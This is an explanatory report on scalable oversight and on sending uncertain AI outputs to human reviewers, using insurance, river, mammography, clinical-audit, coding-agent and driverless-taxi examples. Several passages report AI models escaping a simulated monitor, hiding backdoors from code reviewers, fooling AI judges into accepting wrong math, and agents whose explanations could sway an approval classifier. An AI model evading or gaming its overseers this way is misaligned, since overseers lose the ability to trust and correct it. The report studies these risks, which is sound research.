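Sometimes no single person can judge an answer, but several people each know part of what is needed to judge it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can't say what is wrong with a patient but is sure it isn't heart disease.

Suppose an AI chooses among K possible diagnoses, each from a different field. For every patient, the researchers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the illness belongs to that field. Usually the specialist says no. Let q be the share of those cases in which the AI had avoided the diagnosis that the specialist ruled out. The AI's accuracy A is then

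A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

This works because an AI that is right never picks a diagnosis that a specialist correctly rules out, while one that is wrong picks it with probability 1/(K − 1). With four diagnoses and q at 90 percent, accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent. At that accuracy, about 386 such answers give as precise an estimate as 100 full diagnoses.

The method measures how often the AI is right without anyone knowing any of the correct diagnoses, but it can't identify which of the remaining answers are wrong. It's also sensitive to the specialists' mistakes, since with four options a one-point error in q moves the estimate by three points.

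### When the gap widens

A stronger AI makes mistakes that are harder to find, but it can also be a better critic of another AI's work. Which effect wins is an empirical question. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to answer it by treating oversight as a game between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to get around the oversight. They borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use, in which

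chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard has a 50 percent chance of winning when both sides have equal ratings, and wins one game in eleven when it is 400 points behind. Each model had a general rating, based on public votes between chatbots' answers, and a separate rating for each side of each game. The team worked out how a model's game rating rises with its general rating. They expected the game rating to stay flat below some minimum ability, climb in a straight line, and flatten again once players can't improve, as when they play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

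The table gives the estimated success rates for overseeing a model whose general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a malfunction hidden in a program | 10.0% |
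| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have by far the highest success rate, but its judge could succeed half the time by flipping a coin. The rates also assume the most favorable use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, would succeed 59 percent of the time. Nested oversight also assumes that a model that has passed oversight can be trusted to oversee the next one.

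Some trends were more encouraging than the success rates. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped attackers more than reviewers, but only because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those written by weaker models.

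A simulated game can compare oversight arrangements under the same conditions and show whether ability favors the overseer or the overseen, but it can't give the odds that a real system would escape its overseers. The models deceived because their prompts told them to, and another language model was used to determine whether the AI in Wargames had escaped. Engels and colleagues say the backdoors were often obvious to humans. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and the estimates for larger gaps come from extending straight lines beyond them.

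A judge's own skill may matter more than its lead over the model it judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school math problems against various AI judges. Models tended to fool their judge less thoroughly when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69). The link with the judge's lead over the model was weaker (−0.30) and could be chance. Even the best of the main judges accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. If Wang is right, better judges would help even if the AI improved just as fast. But the twelve combinations of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and in eleven of them the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas scalable oversight needs to work when the judge is weaker.

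Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge directly by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The solver then fooled it sooner, although letting the solver answer the critic made up for much of the loss. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced debate with a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 points better with this format than with debate, but two stronger tiers of judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. A method that suits today's judges may therefore need replacing as the gap between judge and AI changes. Advisers who cooperate could also agree on something false, which debate is meant to prevent.

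The experiments here give no reason to doubt Bodkin and colleagues' statement that production use is undocumented. Kenton and colleagues ran their experiment inside a leading laboratory, but it was research on problems with known answers. They say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without known answers. Companies keep much of their training private, so there may be production use that isn't documented. Bodkin and colleagues describe automatic reviews as one of the guardrails on AI-written code at Anthropic, and an AI that reviews another AI's code is a critic of a sort. Such reviews are scalable oversight if they help people judge code they couldn't have judged alone, but not if they just spare people from reading it.

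## Sending uncertain cases to people: how the rule works

The insurer's staff can read 1,000 of the day's 10,000 claims, and so far they have picked them at random. They would stop more errors by reading the claims most likely to be wrong. Passing a case from an automatic system to a person, or to a more careful checker, is called *escalation*. The usual way to choose the cases is by a *confidence score*, a number that estimates how likely each output is to be right.

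Managers used the same idea long before computers. Under the exception principle, which the American engineer Frederick Taylor promoted in the early 1900s, subordinates handle routine matters and the manager hears only about unusual ones. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models this kind of arrangement formally. It is hard to find the person who can solve a given problem, so production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists. These workers know when they can't solve a problem, but a language model will often answer anyway, so the organization needs to estimate when the language model's answer is wrong.

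### When a review is worth its cost

The standard rule, which comes from Chow, is to reject a case when even the most probable answer isn't probable enough. Chow developed it for machines that read printed characters, where worn print and noise in the device made some characters hard to identify. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow treated the task as a decision with penalties attached, and looked for the rule that makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out how errors fall as rejections rise.

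How probable is enough depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, c the cost of a review, L the cost of an escaped error, and s the chance that the reviewer catches an error. Then the average cost of each option is

accept without review: p × L

review: c + p × (1 − s) × L

Reviewing is cheaper when p × s × L is greater than c, so the rule is to escalate when

p > c / (s × L)

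If a review costs $5, an escaped error costs $200 and reviewers catch 90 percent of errors, the threshold is 5 / 180, or 2.8 percent. If reviewers catch only half, the threshold rises to 5 percent because each review prevents less harm. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's original rule is the special case in which whoever takes over is always right. If the reviewers in this example were always right, the threshold would be 2.5 percent.

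The rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this fact to avoid estimating exact probabilities. If the threshold is below 10 percent, a claim with a 10 percent chance of error goes to a reviewer, and so does one with a 60 percent chance. But if reviewers are too busy to read everything above the threshold, the difference between 10 and 60 percent matters again.

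The derivation assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct output. If the insurer's staff overturn 2 percent of the correct decisions they read, and each of those mistakes also costs $200, the threshold rises from 2.8 to 4.9 percent.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a model that uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. Review improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the days escalated to them. In one arrangement, the reviewer had to be right more than 93 percent of the time. A simulated reviewer who was right 90 percent of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7 to 91.3 percent, while one who was right 95 percent of the time raised it to 93.6 percent.

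They also weighted the two kinds of error differently, counting a missed warm day as equal to 100 reviews and a false alarm as equal to three. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of safe water is worth reviewing if it has more than a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but a prediction of warm water is worth reviewing only if that chance is above 33 percent. The insurer would likewise want a much lower threshold for reviewing a decision to refuse a cancer treatment than for reviewing a decision to pay a small bill.

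### The insurer's least confident claims

Suppose the insurer's AI gives every claim a confidence score, and the 1,000 claims with the lowest scores contain 300 of the 500 errors. Reach rises from 10 to 60 percent. The staff catch 270 errors and 230 escape, about half as many as escape under random selection. To catch 270 errors by random selection, the staff would have to read 6,000 claims a day.

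Reading those 1,000 claims costs $5,000 and prevents $54,000 of harm. The other 9,000 contain 200 errors, a rate of 2.2 percent, which is below the threshold. Reading them all would cost $45,000 and prevent $36,000 of harm.

Now suppose the number of claims rises tenfold while the staff and the AI's error rate stay the same. The 1,000 claims that the staff read are now the 1 percent the AI is least confident about. Suppose these contain 12 percent of all errors.

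| Claims a day | How the staff choose 1,000 | Errors they see | Stopped | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At random | 50 | 45 | 455 |
| 10,000 | Lowest confidence | 300 | 270 | 230 |
| 100,000 | At random | 50 | 45 | 4,955 |
| 100,000 | Lowest confidence | 600 | 540 | 4,460 |

The staff stop twice as many errors as before, yet the escape rate nearly doubles, from 2.3 to 4.46 percent. The AI's error rate would have to fall from 5 to about 2.6 percent to bring the escape rate back to 2.3 percent, and to about 0.26 percent to keep the number of escaped errors at 230 a day. Both figures hold only if the least confident 1 percent of cases still contains 12 percent of the errors.

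If the staff stays the same size, supervision depends more on the score as the number of claims grows. At 10,000 claims, the score lets the staff stop six times as many errors as random selection would, and at 100,000 claims, twelve times as many. At that volume, 99 percent of claims take effect with no check other than their score. If the score stopped working, the staff might stop 45 errors a day instead of 540.

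A better score wouldn't solve the problem, though. Even if every claim sent for review were wrong, the staff would stop only 900 errors, and the other 4,100 would get through.

Yu and colleagues show that when the staff can't read every claim above the threshold, they should start with the claims where a review saves the most on average and work down. The average saving is p × s × L − c, so a mistake that would cause a large loss can deserve a review before a more likely mistake that would cause a smaller one. Each additional review saves no more than the one before it, so the first reviewers an organization hires are worth the most.

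### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated system gives outputs a score of 95 percent, 95 percent of them are correct. The table sorts the insurer's 10,000 claims into four groups and compares three scores that its AI might give them.

| Claims | Errors | Actually right | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
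| 1,000 | 300 | 70% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 95% | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 98% | 98% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 99% | 99% | 99.9% | 95% |

Score A is calibrated. Score B is overconfident but ranks the claims in the same order as A. Score C is also calibrated, because 95 percent of all claims are right, but it is useless for choosing which claims to read.

If the staff read exactly 1,000 claims, Scores A and B work equally well, since both pick the first group. The results differ when the insurer uses the 2.8 percent threshold to decide how many claims to review. The first two groups qualify under Score A, but Score B gives the second group only a 1 percent chance of error, so nobody reads those claims, although reading them would cost $10,000 and prevent $18,000 of harm.

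Chow's 1970 paper also showed that if the probabilities are right, the error rate can be calculated from how often the system rejects cases, without knowing the true answers. Adding up the chances of error gives the correct total of 500 under Score A but only 139 under Score B, so an insurer that trusted Score B would underestimate its errors by more than two thirds.

Overconfidence like Score B's is fairly easy to repair. The insurer could determine the correct answers for a sample of claims, find that a score of 99 percent really means 95, and relabel it. No relabeling can help Score C, because claims that share a score would still share one afterward.

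Researchers therefore measure the two properties separately. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It is zero for A and C and 3.6 percentage points for B. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.83 for A and B and 0.5 for C, which is no better than a coin toss.

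An estimate that ranks errors well can still lead to poor decisions about which cases to review. Yu and colleagues combined six signals to estimate the river model's errors, and their estimate ranked the errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.869). But it sent 44 percent of days to review instead of 31 percent, and its total cost was over a third higher. The threshold for safe-water predictions was 1 percent, so the estimate had to be accurate for very small risks, but it had only 1,195 examples to learn from. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found a related problem in classifying remote-sensing images. Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class can do better.

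### Where a language model's score comes from

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is "pay" or "deny", the probability of that word can serve as the score. Longer answers are harder to score. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different strings can express the same answer, and that post-training often skews the probabilities. One workaround, described in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token for "True" as the score.

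A simpler method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works even when the company that runs the model doesn't reveal token probabilities, but the rating can depend on how the question is worded, according to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026).

A third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If the answers are free text, software first has to group them by meaning. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one. The score can also come from a second model that judges the first one's answer, much as a critic does in debate experiments.

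It isn't clear which method is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favors stated confidence over token probabilities, one that favors token probabilities for less common questions, and one that favors agreement over stated confidence. It also shows that which method does best can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same.

Researchers agree more that models tend to be overconfident. Hu and colleagues blame tests that mark answers only as right or wrong, since a guess then scores at least as well as "I don't know". Reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward makes calibration worse. The confidence that small models report may be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported close to maximum confidence more than 90 percent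 of the time, whether or not they were right.

Larger systems do better, but not nearly as well as the insurer's. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI agents 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agents stated their confidence in each verdict, and the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, compared with 0.83 in the insurance example. Claude Sonnet 5 was among the better agents, and its figures imply that people would have to read the less confident half of its cases to see about 70 percent of its errors. The insurer's staff see 60 percent of the errors by reading a tenth of the claims, so the insurance example makes escalation look more effective than it would be with these agents.

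More accurate agents weren't better at ranking their own errors (the correlation was −0.12). GPT-5.4 got 72.8 percent of the development cases right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5 percent. But when Chatrath and colleagues required people and AI together to be right at least 76 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 needed human review for 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could meet the requirement only by sending every case to a person. For these figures, the researchers assumed that reviewers resolve 90 percent of escalated cases correctly, so escalation could not have raised combined accuracy above 90 percent.

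Chatbot users often get no confidence score and have to judge the chatbot's confidence from its wording. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters assessed 5,620 answers, and 75.3 percent of the wrong ones contained no expression of doubt.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule is based on how likely the machine is to be wrong. Whether a review helps also depends on the person reviewing, and the catch rate s may differ from case to case. The insurer's ordinary staff catch 90 percent of errors in routine claims but only 30 percent in gene-therapy claims, so the threshold is 2.8 percent for routine claims and 8.3 percent for gene-therapy claims. If there is time for only one more review, a routine claim with a 10 percent chance of error should come before a gene-therapy claim with a 20 percent chance, assuming equal costs, because staff would stop an average of 0.09 errors by reading the first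 and 0.06 by reading the second.

Learning-to-defer methods estimate this from data. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces them to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues and describes the version that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020. The system has one output for each possible answer, plus one for "defer". It is trained on past cases for which researchers know both the true answer and what the person said. Each case strengthens the output for the true answer, and strengthens "defer" only if the person was right. In use, the system follows its strongest output, so the ideal system hands over a case when the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) proves that, with several experts, the best rule is to follow whoever is most likely to be right. The insurer could use this to decide which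 claims go to its few specialists.

People's accuracy also changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. Their system also considers how often the person has been right recently. In tests with simulated experts, it beat standard learning to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech. In real use, the system would have feedback on the person's accuracy only for cases that it had handed over and someone had later verified.

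This form of the rule works poorly for AI that outperforms its supervisors. Under it, a handover replaces the machine's answer with the person's, so an AI that is more likely to be right on every case never defers. The cost rule can still send cases to a weaker reviewer who checks the AI's answer, because it depends on the share of errors she catches.

### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can turn a score of any quality into a guarantee, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) applies it to escalation. Suppose the insurer has 999 past claims for which it knows the right decision. For each, it calculates a misfit, which is one minus the probability the AI gave to the right decision. It sorts the misfits from lowest to highest and uses the 980th as a cutoff. For a new claim, it calculates the misfit of "pay" and of "deny" and keeps each decision whose misfit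 doesn't exceed the cutoff. If only one decision remains, the insurer applies it without human review, and if both remain, a person decides.

If the new claim comes from the same mix as the old ones, the misfit score of its right decision is equally likely to land in any of 1,000 places in the ranking. It has a 98 percent chance of landing in the first 980, so the rule keeps the right decision at least 98 percent of the time. This guarantee holds even if the score measures misfit poorly, but the rule then leaves more claims with both decisions, so people have more work.

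A 98 percent guarantee may be weaker than it sounds. The insurer's arrangement already meets it, because the right decision always survives in the 1,000 escalated claims, and the 200 errors in the other 9,000 are 2 percent of the total. The guarantee is also an average over all claims, so if 200 of the day's claims concern rare diseases, half of those could go through with the wrong decision and it could still hold.

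The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together wouldn't change the probabilities. If the insurer starts receiving gene-therapy claims that were absent from the 999, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

A different version does without this assumption. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a method that adjusts a system's caution after every decision:

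new caution = old caution + step size × (loss − target)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and the target is 2 percent, a single error raises caution as much as 49 right decisions lower it. In the long run, the error rate settles at or below the target even if the cases change, provided that enough caution prevents errors. But the method needs feedback on whether each decision was wrong, and the insurer doesn't get that feedback for claims that nobody opens. In a week with many errors, the method could also require far more reviews than the staff can do.

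### Confident errors

Escalation can't catch an error that has a high score. The insurer has 200 such errors a day, and they may not be harmless.

Such errors can arise in contracts, which often give ordinary words special meanings. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names in an attached list. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. An AI that sees only this clause can't tell that the word has a narrower meaning than usual, and one model wrongly answered that the distributor must also report use of a similar name that isn't on the list.

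Wu and Xiao tested this with invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44 percent of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 15 percent for words used in their normal sense. Across all the words, it repeated 41 percent of its wrong answers in all ten further tries. On the redefined words, disagreement between those tries distinguished errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.56, and the model's stated confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.46. A second model would have been a poor check, because DeepSeek also made 78 percent of GPT-6 Astra's errors, compared with the 29 percent expected if their errors were independent.

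Insurance policies are full of such definitions. Supplying them corrected about half of the errors in real contracts, and for the model Jev it also raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.64 to 0.87. So an insurer may gain more by giving its AI the relevant definitions than by refining the score. The contract figures are rough, because an AI drafted the answer key, and when two models checked 20 of its answers, both agreed with only 13.

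The score can also fail when the whole situation is new. Yu and colleagues built a model for one site on the Columbia River, where it was wrong on 7 percent of days and Chow's rule escalated 31 percent of days. When they applied the same model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34 to 83 percent of days, but the rule escalated only 8 to 36 percent. At most of the new stations, people would therefore review about the same share of days as before, or a smaller one, even though the model was far less reliable. Language models show a milder version of this problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of questions and 30.5 points on unfamiliar ones. Extra training cut these gaps to 9.7 and 18.2 points.

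One remedy is to test whether the case is unusual. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model can't separate the possible answers, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything in its training data. A novelty test can ignore the model's confidence. Yu and colleagues' test measured how far each day's readings were from the training data, and it flagged every day at all ten stations. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, flagging every day was the cheapest policy at eight of them, but it means people check everything, which escalation was supposed to avoid. A novelty test would also probably miss the redefined trademarks, because the words and the clause look ordinary.

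If the staff open only low-confidence claims, they learn nothing about errors in the rest. They find 270 errors a day whether the other 9,000 claims contain 200 errors or 2,000. To estimate that number, the insurer has to check some of the confident claims at random. With a fixed staff, each of those checks replaces a check on a claim that is more likely to be wrong.

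## Escalation in working systems

Like the insurer, organizations that already escalate cases can struggle to find out about errors in the cases they don't escalate. Breast screening, patient-record auditing, AI coding and driverless taxis all use escalation, but they differ in what triggers it, how much work reaches a person, and whether anyone finds out what happened in the rest.

### Breast screening in Sweden

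In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms need the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

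The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The insurer's rule is riskier because nobody reads a claim with a high confidence score, whereas at least one radiologist read every examination.

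*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. If every examination in the comparison group was read exactly twice, examinations with AI averaged 1.12 readings, so a second radiologist read about 12 percent of them. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and false alarms didn't rise significantly.

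These figures leave out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed. To find those cancers, the researchers later counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due (or within two years, for women who have had their last screening). These diagnoses often follow a symptom the woman has noticed. They don't depend on the AI's score or the radiologist's reading, so they provide independent ground truth about cases that the screening had cleared.

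Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. The difference could be due to chance, since the ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless described the result as fewer missed cancers. The trial aimed to show that AI support was at most 20 percent worse than double reading, and it narrowly did, since the data are compatible with an interval cancer rate up to 18 percent higher.

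The interval cancers also make it possible to calculate sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found:

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5 percent

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0 percent

(The published figure for the second is 73.8 percent, because the researchers didn't round the rates first.) This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But sensitivity also rises if screening finds more slow-growing tumors that would never have caused symptoms, and finding those doesn't help anyone. The European paper describes this explanation as unlikely because most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumors that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

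Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of what screening missed. Some start growing after the examination, so nobody could have seen them, and some slow cancers that a radiologist missed are found only at the next screening. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair, since new fast-growing tumors should be about equally common in both groups. But it can't separate the effects of the AI's two uses. The additional cancers detected may be due mainly to the help the AI gave radiologists and not to sending the right cases to a second reader.

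Some evidence suggests that the score is weakest for interval cancers, the ones that screening misses, where it matters most. In data from Norway's screening program, the AI version that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0 percent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have had a single reader. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, but its share of interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5 percent. A hospital that tested the newer version only on cancers found at screening would see a clear improvement, even though the AI had become no better at flagging interval cancers.

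### Auditing patient records

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases. Each case had a reference verdict, which allows a similar check without waiting. The agents answered yes or no, or reported that the data were missing or medically ambiguous. A case counted as going to a clinician if the agent's stated confidence was below a threshold.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, yet GPT-5.4 needed review for 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6 percent. Chatrath and colleagues combine the agent's work and the clinician's in one equation:

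combined accuracy = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

With their published results, and reviewers who are right 90 percent of the time, this gives

GPT-5.4: 0.608 × 0.782 + 0.392 × 0.90 = 82.8 percent

Sonnet 5: 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 85.6 percent

GPT-5.4 escalated a third more cases than Sonnet 5, but its answers on the cases it kept were less accurate (78 percent, compared with 84 percent). Its confidence was a poorer guide to its errors, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.68 for Sonnet 5. More of its wrong answers had high confidence, and reviewers spent more of their time on answers that were already right.

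Both results are well above the target of 76 percent because the researchers left a margin for chance. They chose each threshold on half of the cases, where it had to reach 81 percent, and then tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if the lower end of the statistical range for its result was at least 76 percent. GLM-5.2 sent just 10.9 percent of cases to review and reached 76.2 percent, but its range went down to 72.5, so it failed. Across all the targets they tried, 95 percent of the thresholds passed with the five-point margin and 46 percent without it. A threshold that an organization sets on past cases could easily do worse on new ones.

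Review shares at a single target are only a rough comparison, because an agent that states only a few different confidence values can't set its threshold exactly. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen ranked its errors better. Yet Qwen needed review for 61.9 percent of cases, compared with 33.9 percent for MiniMax, because its nearest available threshold gave a combined accuracy of 87.4 percent, far above the target. Coarse thresholds can't explain Sonnet 5's advantage over GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 5 achieved higher combined accuracy with less review.

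The study's main weakness is that it had no human reviewers and instead assumed that clinicians would be right 90 percent of the time. Chatrath and colleagues calculated the minimum accuracy clinicians would need for an agent to pass. It was 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4, so at 75 percent, only Sonnet 5 would pass. A single figure for all reviews may also be too generous, since the cases an agent is unsure about could be hard for people as well.

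Judged against the reference verdicts, Sonnet 5 got about 11 percent of all cases wrong without sending them for review, and GPT-5.4 about 13 percent. A hospital that used either agent on new records wouldn't have reference verdicts, so it would have to trust that its patients resemble the ones in the test.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Its original default was to ask the user before each such step, but users approved 97 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, another AI model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

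Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

- Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check, and so do actions that the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode ignores any advance permission broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
- Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers keep a history of those files and can inspect the changes later.
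- Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no check that blocks when in doubt. If this check flags an action, a second step reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Both steps receive the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, as the math solver trained by Kenton and colleagues persuaded its judge to accept wrong solutions.

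| Test | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 invented attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check can only release actions that the first has blocked, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch dangerous actions that the first check allowed. For every 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts the number blocked from 850 to 40. But it also lets more dangerous actions through, about nine of the 52 instead of about three. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

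In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The second check adds more reasoning, but that doesn't always prevent these errors. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

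When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, without involving a person. Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it stops instead. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would have to attempt about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 blocks, so this fallback should mostly affect sessions where the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier rejects. A dangerous action that the classifier approves doesn't count toward either limit. Neither announcement gives the share of sessions that return to the user this way, though at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions contained at least one block.

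It is hard to know what happens after an approval. The 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic's August announcement also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have done so to suit the task, and this comparison also leaves out any harm in sessions that the safety system didn't flag.

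Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic used some of the results to improve it, and some of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, auto mode also blocked far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. These results measure how well the classifier handles planted dangers, but not how often real ones occur.

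People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of how people used Claude Code up to early 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

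If so, experienced users have switched from checking actions beforehand to watching them as they happen. That saves a lot of attention and works well for mistakes they can undo, but interrupting an agent won't restore a database it has already deleted. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experience may not fully explain the difference, since people who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who give up early.

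### Remote help for driverless taxis

When a driverless Waymo taxi meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, its software sends a request to a remote human agent, who answers a question or suggests a path. The car continues to drive itself and can reject the suggestion. The agents don't watch the cars for signs of trouble, so they give no advice when the software mistakes an ambiguous situation for a clear one and sends no request.

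The latest official figures are from 17 February 2026. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. The fleet includes parked and charging cars, so each agent covers fewer than 43 moving cars. Waymo also reports over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty.

None of this shows how often people get involved. If a request took 30 seconds to answer, 70 agents could handle three or four requests per ride, but they might equally spend most of their time waiting. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their staff step in. His office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven refused to say, and argued that they were hiding how autonomous their vehicles are.

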